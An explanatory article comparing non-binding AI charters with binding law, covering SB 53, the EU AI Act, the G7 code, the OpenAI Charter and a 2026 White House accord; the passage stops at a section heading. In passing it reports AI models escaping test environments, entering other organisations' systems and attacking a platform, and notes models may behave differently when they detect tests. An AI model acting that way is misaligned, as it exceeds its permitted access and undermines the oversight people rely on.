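# Charters of principles and binding law for the development of advanced AI

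## What separates a charter of principles from binding law?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models, and many other organisations build products on them. Some of the risks are unusual for software. A model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or resist attempts to correct it or shut it down. In response, governments, companies and campaigners have published charters that set out how developers ought to behave, and legislatures in a few places have passed laws that developers can be taken to court for breaking.

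A charter is a published set of principles, rights or promises about how AI should develop, with no legal force of its own. A document titled a code of conduct, declaration or bill of rights is a charter if no court can hold anyone to it. Binding law is a statute, regulation or treaty in force that creates duties which a court, regulator or other authority can enforce or rule on. A bill still before parliament is not binding law.

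Charters are a form of soft law, which covers all norms that aim to guide conduct but create no directly enforceable legal duty. Regulators' guidance and most technical standards are also soft law. A voluntary commitment is narrower than soft law as a whole. It is a promise by a named developer to do what the law does not require, such as the safety promises that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

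*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard law from soft law largely by who writes it. In its account, hard law comes from legislatures and executives, while soft law tends to come from companies, non-profits, standards bodies and industry associations. Authorship is a useful first clue to whether a text is binding but a poor test, because ministries and regulators also publish a great deal of soft law.

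### Binding is one question, precise is another

A norm is binding if its legal status lets a court or regulator hold someone to it, and precise if its wording lets a reader tell in advance which conduct complies. Critics of charters often treat vagueness and unenforceability as a single fault, but they are separate properties. The difference in wording is usually described as one between principles and rules. A principle states an aim and leaves the means open, while a rule specifies what the actor must do. Both principles and rules can be legally binding or non-binding, which gives four combinations.

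California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, is binding and precise where it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, is binding but vague. It forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide which agreements qualify. Agenda 21, a programme for sustainable development that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is precise but not binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes its norms as highly elaborated, though the governments clearly did not intend them as law. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in 2017, are neither binding nor precise.

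The choice between principle and rule is partly a choice about timing. Abbott and colleagues illustrate it with driving. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" settles beforehand what is unacceptable, and a legislature usually does the settling. "Do not drive recklessly" leaves the decision until afterwards, when a court can look at the road, the weather and the driver. (Lawyers call the second kind a "standard", a word that in AI policy more often means a technical specification.)

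A precise rule is also not necessarily stricter than a vague one. If drivers on a road normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 40, a sign reading "drive slowly" would slow them down more than a speed limit of 55 would. Similarly, a vague charter could constrain a developer more than a detailed one, provided the developer reads it in good faith.

To tell whether a text is binding, one has to look at who adopted it, with what powers, and with what stated intent. Its substance doesn't show this, because an explicitly non-binding conference declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty or a domestic statute.

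### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and four other scholars of law and international relations, including Duncan Snidal, used the term "legalization" for how law-like an international arrangement is. They split it into three dimensions.

- Obligation means that a rule or commitment legally binds the actor, so that others can scrutinise its conduct under the general rules, procedures and discourse of law.
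- Precision means that the rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorise or forbid.
- Delegation means that third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to resolve disputes and, in some cases, to make further rules.

An actor under a legal obligation cannot justify breaking it by appealing only to changed preferences, interests or power. It has to argue from the legal text, its purpose and its exceptions. If an actor breaks a non-binding commitment, the others can still complain, but they have no legal claim or remedy.

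Each of the three dimensions is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, created precise and binding rules but delegated almost no authority to carry them out. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise, but its signatories signalled that it was not a legal agreement by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations.

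When they rank the possible combinations, Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision. They put precision last because vagueness does limited harm where somebody has the authority to resolve it. American courts have spent more than a century building a body of precedent on the Sherman Act's few words, and European courts and regulators did the same with the competition articles of the 1957 Treaty of Rome. Where nobody has that authority, the actors a norm is meant to govern end up interpreting it themselves.

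A company that signs a charter committing it to "responsible" development normally also decides what counts as responsible, and nobody can overrule it. So although AI laws also use vague terms, vagueness weakens a charter more than it weakens a statute.

Legal status does not guarantee a strong obligation, though. The UN climate convention requires its parties to act on emissions, but only after they have considered their own development priorities. The International Monetary Fund's founding articles require members merely to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Conversely, many UN General Assembly declarations state norms in unconditional language, although the Assembly has no formal power to legislate.

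Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can investigate whether legalization improves it. Under their definition, whether people follow a document doesn't affect whether it is a charter or a law. Their scheme needs some adjustment for AI companies because they wrote mainly about states, which often have no court above them. Companies are usually subject to a court, so for a frontier developer, moving from a charter to a statute tends to increase obligation and delegation together.

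### The parts of an enforceable duty

A whole charter or statute is too large a thing to test for enforceability. It is easier to take one duty at a time and ask five questions about it:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. What do they owe, and by when?
3. Who monitors whether they have done it?
4. Who decides a dispute about it?
5. What follows a breach?

The duty to report a serious incident is a good test case for the difference, because it exists both as a promise and as law. Such incidents have already occurred. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts from July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing.

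In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a code for the companies that build the most capable AI. That code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, offers "voluntary guidance" that organisations "should" follow. On incidents, it asks them to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting", according to the National Law Review.

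Only organisations that choose to endorse the code have commitments under it, and they commit only to working towards its aims. The code sets no deadline and names no single office that must receive reports, listing industry, governments, civil society and academia as possible recipients. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) records that the G7 called on the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to find ways of monitoring how companies apply the code. The monitoring that followed is a voluntary survey in which developers describe their own practices in seven sections, which the OECD estimates takes three to four hours. Nobody has authority to decide whether a developer has fallen short of the code, and a developer that does so faces embarrassment at most.

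Each of the five questions has an answer in SB 53. The duty falls on frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces, they must report any critical safety incident involving their frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

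The exact wording matters even here. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the statute counts from discovery. A company that took two months to notice an incident would already have missed the first deadline, but would still have 15 days under the second.

The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office to report to the Legislature every year from 1 January 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so the public depends on what the Office passes on. The same statute creates a civil penalty for noncompliance. The state's Attorney General enforces it, and a court decides the case if the developer contests it.

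The European Union's AI Act imposes a comparable duty on providers of the most powerful models and backs it with fines. But the Act requires the report "without undue delay" and doesn't specify a number of days. Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four elements: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a time limit, and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any element is missing, and that without a stated time limit, there is no point at which a developer breaches it.

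That seems too strict. Courts routinely apply phrases like "due care", and an authority with the power to fine could reasonably decide that a four-month silence was undue delay. But without a number, neither the developer nor the regulator can know beforehand on which day waiting becomes unlawful, and a cautious regulator may hesitate to bring any but the most blatant case. In a text with no authority behind it, the missing number would make the requirement ineffective.

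### What governments have written down

Schwab and colleagues also provide the best available count of how much AI governance is binding. They examined nineteen national jurisdictions and the European Union, which they call "AI middle powers". None of these hosts a frontier developer, and the study does not cover the United States or China.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept the 101 texts that defined general-purpose AI, or a recognised subclass such as generative AI, or that responded to risks specific to such systems. They then extracted every provision in four areas: systemic-risk assessment, model evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the monitoring behind them, and serious-incident reporting. An AI model proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher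 checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The final count was 382 provisions, plus 205 cases in which a completed search found nothing.

The useful feature of the method is that it keeps legal status and wording apart. One code records the standing of the text in which a provision sits: hard law, soft law, a strategy, or a non-binding document such as a draft bill. A separate code records the force of the words. A "should" counts as enforceable soft law if the body that issued it holds enforcement powers, and as a non-enforceable recommendation otherwise. Sorted by wording, the provisions look like this:

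| Wording | Provisions | Share of 382 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-enforceable recommendation ("should") | 126 | 33% |
| Enforceable soft law ("should", from a body with enforcement powers) | 55 | 14% |
| Requirement ("must") | 94 | 25% |
| Standing mandate for an institution | 27 | 7% |
| Prohibition ("shall not") | 64 | 17% |
| Reporting duty | 9 | 2% |
| Permission ("may") | 7 | 2% |

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The European Union accounts for 26 of those and Brazil for 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. The label "enforceable" is too strong for some of the 55 provisions in the second row. Under another of the study's codes, only 32 recommendations can be enforced, because they serve as "comply or explain" benchmarks from a body with enforcement powers.

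Most of the 94 "must" requirements appear in documents that, like the General Assembly's declarations, are not hard law. The word "must" has legal force only when a body with the power to make law uses it in a text adopted through the right procedure.

The cases in the study suggest that some of these requirements come from bills and others from the instructions that governments give their own agencies and suppliers. Draft bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil would all place mandatory duties on companies that provide AI models, but none has passed. Japan has no hard law on general-purpose AI, but its 2026 guideline on government purchasing of generative AI sets testing and verification requirements for anyone who wants to sell to the state. A supplier that refuses may lose the contract but breaks no law. Binding law often uses different wording. About half of the 90 bans on particular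 uses of AI are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil phrase nearly all their prohibitions as "shall not", which the researchers count separately from "must".

Of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents that the study found, 19 state no consequence for failing to report, and only three give both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in European Union law, and the third is a Brazilian rule about the courts' own use of generative AI. Outside the European Union, no provider of AI models in the sample has a binding duty in force to report a serious incident.

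Counts like these measure how much a government has written and are a weak guide to how much it can enforce. The researchers recorded each section of a text separately, so a long advisory guideline can have a higher count than a short statute with heavy fines. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, one of the highest totals in the sample. Twelve are binding, and none of those places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

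Schwab and colleagues built their framework partly from the EU AI Act, which they acknowledge partly explains why the European Union covers it most completely. They also left out nearly all voluntary commitments by companies. Their figures therefore describe what governments outside the two leading AI powers have put in writing, and cannot be used to compare developers' own charters.

The largest gap is between what the texts say and what happens in practice. The researchers did not observe whether anyone files the reports these texts call for, or whether an authority acts on them. Some of the experts they consulted described soft law that works much like binding law. A Japanese expert said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's 2026 guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

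## What do the charters and bills of rights for advanced AI say?

Seven texts published between 2017 and 2026 are a fair sample of charters for advanced AI. AI researchers wrote the Asilomar AI Principles, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote a charter for itself. Governments produced the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the G7's Hiroshima code. In 2026, a coalition of campaigners and public figures published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Microsoft drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

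| Text | Authors or signatories | Addressed to | Reason given | Monitoring | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Attendees of a research conference | AI researchers, developers and policymakers | Well-guided AI can help people for centuries | None | None |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Advanced AI should benefit everyone, and a race could crowd out safety | None | None |
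| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | White House science office | Organisations that build or use automated systems | Such systems already threaten people's rights and access to services | Recommends independent evaluation | None |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 governments | Developers of the most advanced AI | Developers need guidance while governments work on firmer rules | Promises monitoring tools | None |
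| Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | Coalition of experts, campaigners and public figures | Legislators, and developers through them | Companies are racing to replace people | Calls for independent oversight | Calls for criminal penalties |
| Humanist AI Code of Conduct (draft, 2026) | Microsoft | Microsoft's own models | People should stay in control of AI | Microsoft applies it itself | None in law |
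| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies and President Trump | The six companies | Each company is responsible for safety and public trust | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None |

None of the seven has a penalty of its own. They differ more in the kinds of clause they use, of which there are roughly five:

- A value names something worth having or protecting, such as human dignity.
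- A right gives a person a claim to something, such as an explanation of a decision.
- A duty requires someone to act, for instance by testing a model before release.
- A prohibition rules something out, such as building a system that can copy itself.
- A procedure sets up a step or an office, such as an outside audit.

Most of the texts mix several kinds of provision, though one usually dominates. Values are the easiest to agree on and the hardest to check. Procedures are harder to agree on but much easier to check, since it is fairly easy to find out whether a company has appointed an auditor.

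### Values, and a company's promises to humanity

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017. The attendees produced 23 principles under three headings: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The organisers included only principles that at least 90 percent of the attendees supported. That threshold probably explains why much of the wording is general, because specific sentences give people more to object to.

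Most of the principles are values. AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". A few principles are closer to duties. Research teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and systems that can improve or copy themselves must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The principles don't specify who would apply those measures or judge whether they were strict. People endorse the list as individuals, so it doesn't bind any company.

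The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 sets out principles for OpenAI's own work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under four headings, OpenAI promises to spread the benefits of AGI widely, to do the research that makes it safe, to stay at the forefront of the technology, and to cooperate with other institutions. OpenAI argued that it needed to stay at the forefront because an organisation without leading systems of its own would have too little influence over how AGI affects society.

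OpenAI's charter includes an unusually concrete promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The charter suggests a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how likely it is to succeed, so an outsider would struggle to show that the conditions had been met.

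OpenAI also says in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. In law, a fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in someone else's interests, and that person can usually sue if the fiduciary does not. Humanity as a whole cannot sue, so the duty in the charter cannot be enforced in the same way.

### Rights, and what a bill of rights needs

The American bill of rights for AI began as a magazine article, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, by the two leaders of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lander and Nelson, 2021). They argued that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed one to guard against the powerful technologies they had created since.

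Their evidence came from systems already in use. Facial recognition had led to wrongful arrests. Health care algorithms had understated the severity of kidney disease in African Americans, which kept some from getting transplants. Mortgage software could infer race and poverty from a postcode. They blamed such failures on unsuitable data, incomplete audits and the narrow range of people involved, and noted that competition makes it tempting to cut corners.

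Lander and Nelson suggested four possible rights: to know when and how AI influences a decision about one's civil rights; to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited; to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance; and to have "meaningful recourse" after harm. A year later, in October 2022, their office published the finished Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has five protections:

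1. Safe and effective systems: people should have protection from systems that are unsafe or do not work.
2. Algorithmic discrimination protections: people should not face discrimination by algorithms.
3. Data privacy: people should have protection from abusive data practices and a say over how others use data about them.
4. Notice and explanation: people should know when someone is using an automated system, and how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
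5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly consider and fix a problem.

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. This includes even a simple program that scores tenants for a landlord, because of its effect on tenants. A frontier model's capabilities alone do not bring it within scope, so the Blueprint is only partly a charter for advanced AI.

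A bill of rights names who holds each right. If an algorithm breaks the rule "You should not face discrimination by algorithms", the person it discriminated against has a complaint, whereas nobody in particular has one when the world falls short of "AI should be fair". In 1913 the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld defined a right in the strict sense as a claim that one person holds against another, who has a matching duty. This definition raises the question of whom each right is against. It also means that a single case can show that an organisation has fallen short. If one applicant never learned that software had rejected them, the organisation failed to give notice, and there is no need to prove harm to society at large.

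The Blueprint provides no remedy for a person whose rights are violated. Courts enforce the original Bill of Rights, for example by throwing out evidence from an unlawful search or striking down a statute that restricts speech. According to its legal disclaimer, the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and it gives nobody a right to sue. A person refused a loan by an algorithm can demand the reasons, but only because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires American lenders to provide them.

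Lander and Nelson's article proposed recourse after harm as a right in itself. The nearest equivalent in the published Blueprint is access to a human being who can sort the problem out, and who would normally work for the organisation that runs the system. Lander and Nelson also acknowledged that listing rights was "just a first step". The federal government could refuse to buy products that failed to respect the rights, require its contractors to respect them, or pass new laws. States could do the same. These measures would have given the rights some force, but each needed a separate decision by someone with the power to make it.

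None of the five protections deals with the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An essay written while the Blueprint was still in preparation, *The right to protection from catastrophic AI risk*, tried to fill that gap. It proposes a right to "a long-term future of human flourishing" and attaches three conditions to the development of transformative AI, a term for AI powerful enough to change society as a whole:

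1. Leading AI safety researchers, working with US regulators, reach a consensus on the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend), a model for an aligned system, and the outlines of reliable failsafes.
2. Developers make sure that the systems they build match that model.
3. Outside researchers and US regulators audit each system before anyone puts it to use.

As written, this is much stricter than anything in the Blueprint. If researchers never solve the alignment problem, nobody is allowed to build transformative AI, and if the technology arrives before the solution, deployment has to wait. The essay acknowledges both consequences and expresses doubt that existing regulatory tools could achieve either.

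The holder of this right is less clearly defined than the Blueprint's. The essay assigns the right to "we" and deliberately leaves open whether that means Americans today, Americans including future generations, or all present and future humans. It also does not define "near the technological frontier" or "consensus". Although the essay presents it as a right, most of its content is a procedure for approving AI systems.

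The essay concedes that the Supreme Court would be unlikely to recognise such a right under the Constitution, and describes its role as aspirational, as a signal and a guide to policy. That seems correct, and other drafts would face the same difficulty. Federal courts in the United States hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury of their own, and a small risk that everyone shares fits that test poorly. Compensation cannot help people who have died in a catastrophe, so the only useful remedies would work in advance, such as a licence that a regulator can refuse or a court order that stops a project. A declaration of the right cannot create these remedies, which come from legislation.

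The essay suggests that government purchasing, the first option Lander and Nelson listed, would be too weak. The federal government and its contractors make up a small part of most markets for AI, while transformative AI could make its developers enormously rich. Enforcement might also have to succeed at the first attempt if AI capabilities advanced suddenly. The essay therefore proposes a federal agency for AI alignment, created by an act of Congress, ideally five to ten years before transformative AI arrives. An agency created decades early might drift from its mission or write counterproductive rules. The essay took the view, common at the time, that transformative AI was at least a decade away.

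### Duties of developers, and duties of models

The G7 code is the most detailed of the seven about what developers should do. It dates from 30 October 2023, as the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) records. Universities, charities and public bodies can endorse it as well as companies. It lists eleven actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development.
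2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
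8. Prioritise research on safety, security and risks to society.
9. Prioritise AI systems that address global problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Take appropriate care over data, privacy and intellectual property.

Some of the explanatory text beneath these headings is specific. Developers should test systems in secure environments at several points, particularly before release, using both internal and independent testers. They should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should store model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where few people can access them. The listed risks include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that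 could affect "an entire city".

The code also comes close to prohibiting some conduct, stating that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. Action 9, by contrast, concerns what AI is for, and a developer could ignore it without making anything more dangerous.

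The code uses the word "must" once in its eight pages, to say that states "must abide by their obligations under international human rights law". Those obligations were already binding. Nearly everything for developers is phrased with "should", "encourage" or "call on", often qualified by "as appropriate". In a few places, organisations "commit" to something. They commit to "devote attention" to the gravest risks and to work with others to assess and adopt measures against them, but the code does not specify which measures would be enough.

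The G7 code is modest partly because it is meant as a stopgap, for organisations to follow while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 governments promised monitoring tools, which led to the voluntary OECD survey. The code provides for no sanctions and encourages organisations to set up self-assessment systems.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, places duties on the company's own AI models, according to THE Journal's report *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules.

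An AI model cannot owe a legal duty, so a code of this kind is in practice a specification that Microsoft has to turn into behaviour through training. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. One advantage of this approach is that outsiders with access to a model can test some of the clauses directly. They can instruct a model to stop and see whether it does, whereas deciding if a company has taken "appropriate" measures requires judgement. A model that passes such a test might still behave differently in real use, particularly if it can detect the test.

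### Prohibitions, and charters as programmes for legislation

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is the most demanding of the seven. Its backers, who include AI experts, former officials and public figures from across American politics, object to what they see as a race to replace people with machines. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was among the organisers. The declaration's demands fall under five aims: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting human experience, preserving individual liberty, and holding AI companies accountable.

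The demands include a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They also include a ban on building systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down, and a requirement that powerful systems have an off-switch.

Charters differ widely on self-replication. The Asilomar principles would allow AI systems to copy themselves under strict controls. Under the G7 code, developers should pay attention to the risk and work with others to reduce it. The Declaration's signatories want self-replication banned.

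The signatories also want criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases. Only a legislature, not a company, can make something a crime, so this clause makes sense only as a request to lawmakers. Much of the Declaration reads the same way.

The Declaration is better judged by whether legislatures adopt any of it than by whether anyone can enforce it. Nobody can, but most of its signatories do not run AI companies and could not carry out its demands themselves. Legislatures would have to add a lot, because a criminal statute has to define the harm, identify which executives are responsible, and settle whether a prosecutor must prove that they knew of the danger or only that they should have known. A declaration can leave all of that open, which is one reason people who disagree about the details can sign it together.

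Other charters would also rely partly on legislation. Lander and Nelson listed new laws among the ways to protect the rights they proposed, and the right to protection from catastrophic risk depends on an agency that only Congress could create.

### Procedures: the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the shortest of the recent charters, with one page of terms and a page of signatures, and it has the most powerful signatories. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

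On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord therefore covers the frontier models of the day, whereas the Asilomar principles and the Pro-Human Declaration use "superintelligence" for something far more capable.

The signing followed several incidents in which AI models reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not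 done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The reason the signatories give is more general. They hold each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and for earning the trust of its customers and the public. To that end, each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
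2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

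The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable.

The accord's design resembles the way large companies control their finances, with internal checks, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. In finance, though, the law requires public companies to have an outside audit, official standards define what accurate accounts are, and in the United States a dedicated board inspects the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of these safeguards. Its auditors assess whether controls work "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The accord also doesn't set a level of risk at which a company has to stop training or withhold a model.

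Reports of the text differ on one word. The Indian news agency ANI, in a report carried by webindia123, writes that companies "must" put the layers in place, while Mascellino writes that they "should". The wording makes no legal difference because, as Mascellino confirms, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

The accord provides for no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution and, according to The Straits Times, called it "a form of protection". The comparison is misleading, because courts can enforce a constitution against the government it binds. "Morally binding" is more accurate. It means that a company that breaks the accord would be doing wrong and could expect criticism, but the same is true of any other voluntary commitment, including those the Biden White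 House obtained from AI companies in 2023.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the measures whether or not the law required them. The statement sets no date for legislation and commits nobody to supporting a bill. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it a "vague reference" that preserves the option of a tougher federal regime.

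The signatories and their allies described the accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg also called it "a start", for an accord "that the whole industry could come to". In Basu's reading, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, seemed to think the job was largely done. Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

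The accord set no deadlines, and the arrangements for carrying it out came later. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Clark (2026) reported in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* that by 4 October Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead American efforts on AI.

Two months later, on 3 December, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and leaders of the companies agreed the first deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The six companies, now including SpaceX in place of its subsidiary xAI, are to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says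 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

The deadlines make the accord easier to check than most of the Asilomar principles. On 1 January 2027, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. How much the audits reveal will depend heavily on the control standards due that month. If those standards are weak or differ from company to company, an auditor could truthfully report that every control works as intended and still reveal little about whether the models are safe.

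## Why would anyone prefer a charter to a law?

Scholars who defend soft law rarely claim that it is better than a well-made statute. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it a "second best" solution that is often "the only game in town, at least initially". He accepts that nobody can directly enforce soft law, that the "good guys" tend to comply while the "bad guys" do not, and that some organisations use it to look as if they are dealing with a problem. He defends it because he thinks the realistic alternative in a new field is usually several years with no law.

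Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they report that public bodies created 36 percent of them, so soft law is not only a way for companies to keep governments away. The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours light regulation, funded Arizona State's work on soft law for AI, as Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclose. Even so, the findings are unflattering to soft law, as only about 30 percent of the programmes publicly mention any means of enforcing or implementing them.

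### Speed

Marchant's main argument is that technology changes faster than legislatures and regulators can respond, which is known as the "pacing problem". In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls debates about nanotechnology fifteen years earlier, in which some participants insisted that only hard law would be adequate. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. Agencies are also limited to the powers a legislature has given them. Marchant saw no existing agency as responsible for problems such as technological unemployment or existential risk from superintelligence, but a charter can address any of them.

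The events of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. By the end of September, six companies had signed the White House Accord, while Congress had passed no frontier AI statute.

But signing a document quickly does not change what developers do. The Accord's first deadline, for hiring auditors, falls three months after the signing. Legislatures have also moved faster than Marchant expected. In 2019 he thought it "safe to say" that AI would not be comprehensively regulated for some time, barring a disaster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and it became law in 2024. California's SB 53 was in force before the incidents of 2026, and so before the Accord.

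### Not knowing which safeguards work

Even a fast legislature might not know what to require. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that drew on industry, academia and civil society, found no consensus on which risks were most pressing. It also found "major uncertainty" about what future systems would be able to do, how to evaluate them, and therefore which legal requirements to impose. If a statute prescribes the wrong safety test, every developer has to pay for it and may neglect a better one.

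Marchant argues that soft law lets different organisations try several approaches at once and drop the ones that fail. The companies that signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) explicitly kept this freedom, saying that their approaches might change because the science was still developing and promising to explain any changes in public.

This is a good argument against prescribing particular safeguards, but a much weaker argument against having a law at all. A legislature that does not know which tests work can still require developers to run some, publish the results and report accidents. The Tony Blair Institute itself recommended a bill with binding duties on risk management and reporting for well-resourced developers, and wanted expert bodies to settle the technical details.

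MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, make a similar proposal for research inside AI companies. They want policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based research protocols. In their account, the incidents of summer 2026 happened during development and testing, before release, because procedures were inadequate to prevent "foreseeable harm". If the harm was foreseeable, ignorance does not explain why the safeguards were missing.

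People learn little from experiments with soft law unless somebody records the results, and most of the programmes in the Arizona State database had no public mechanism even for implementation.

### Reach across borders

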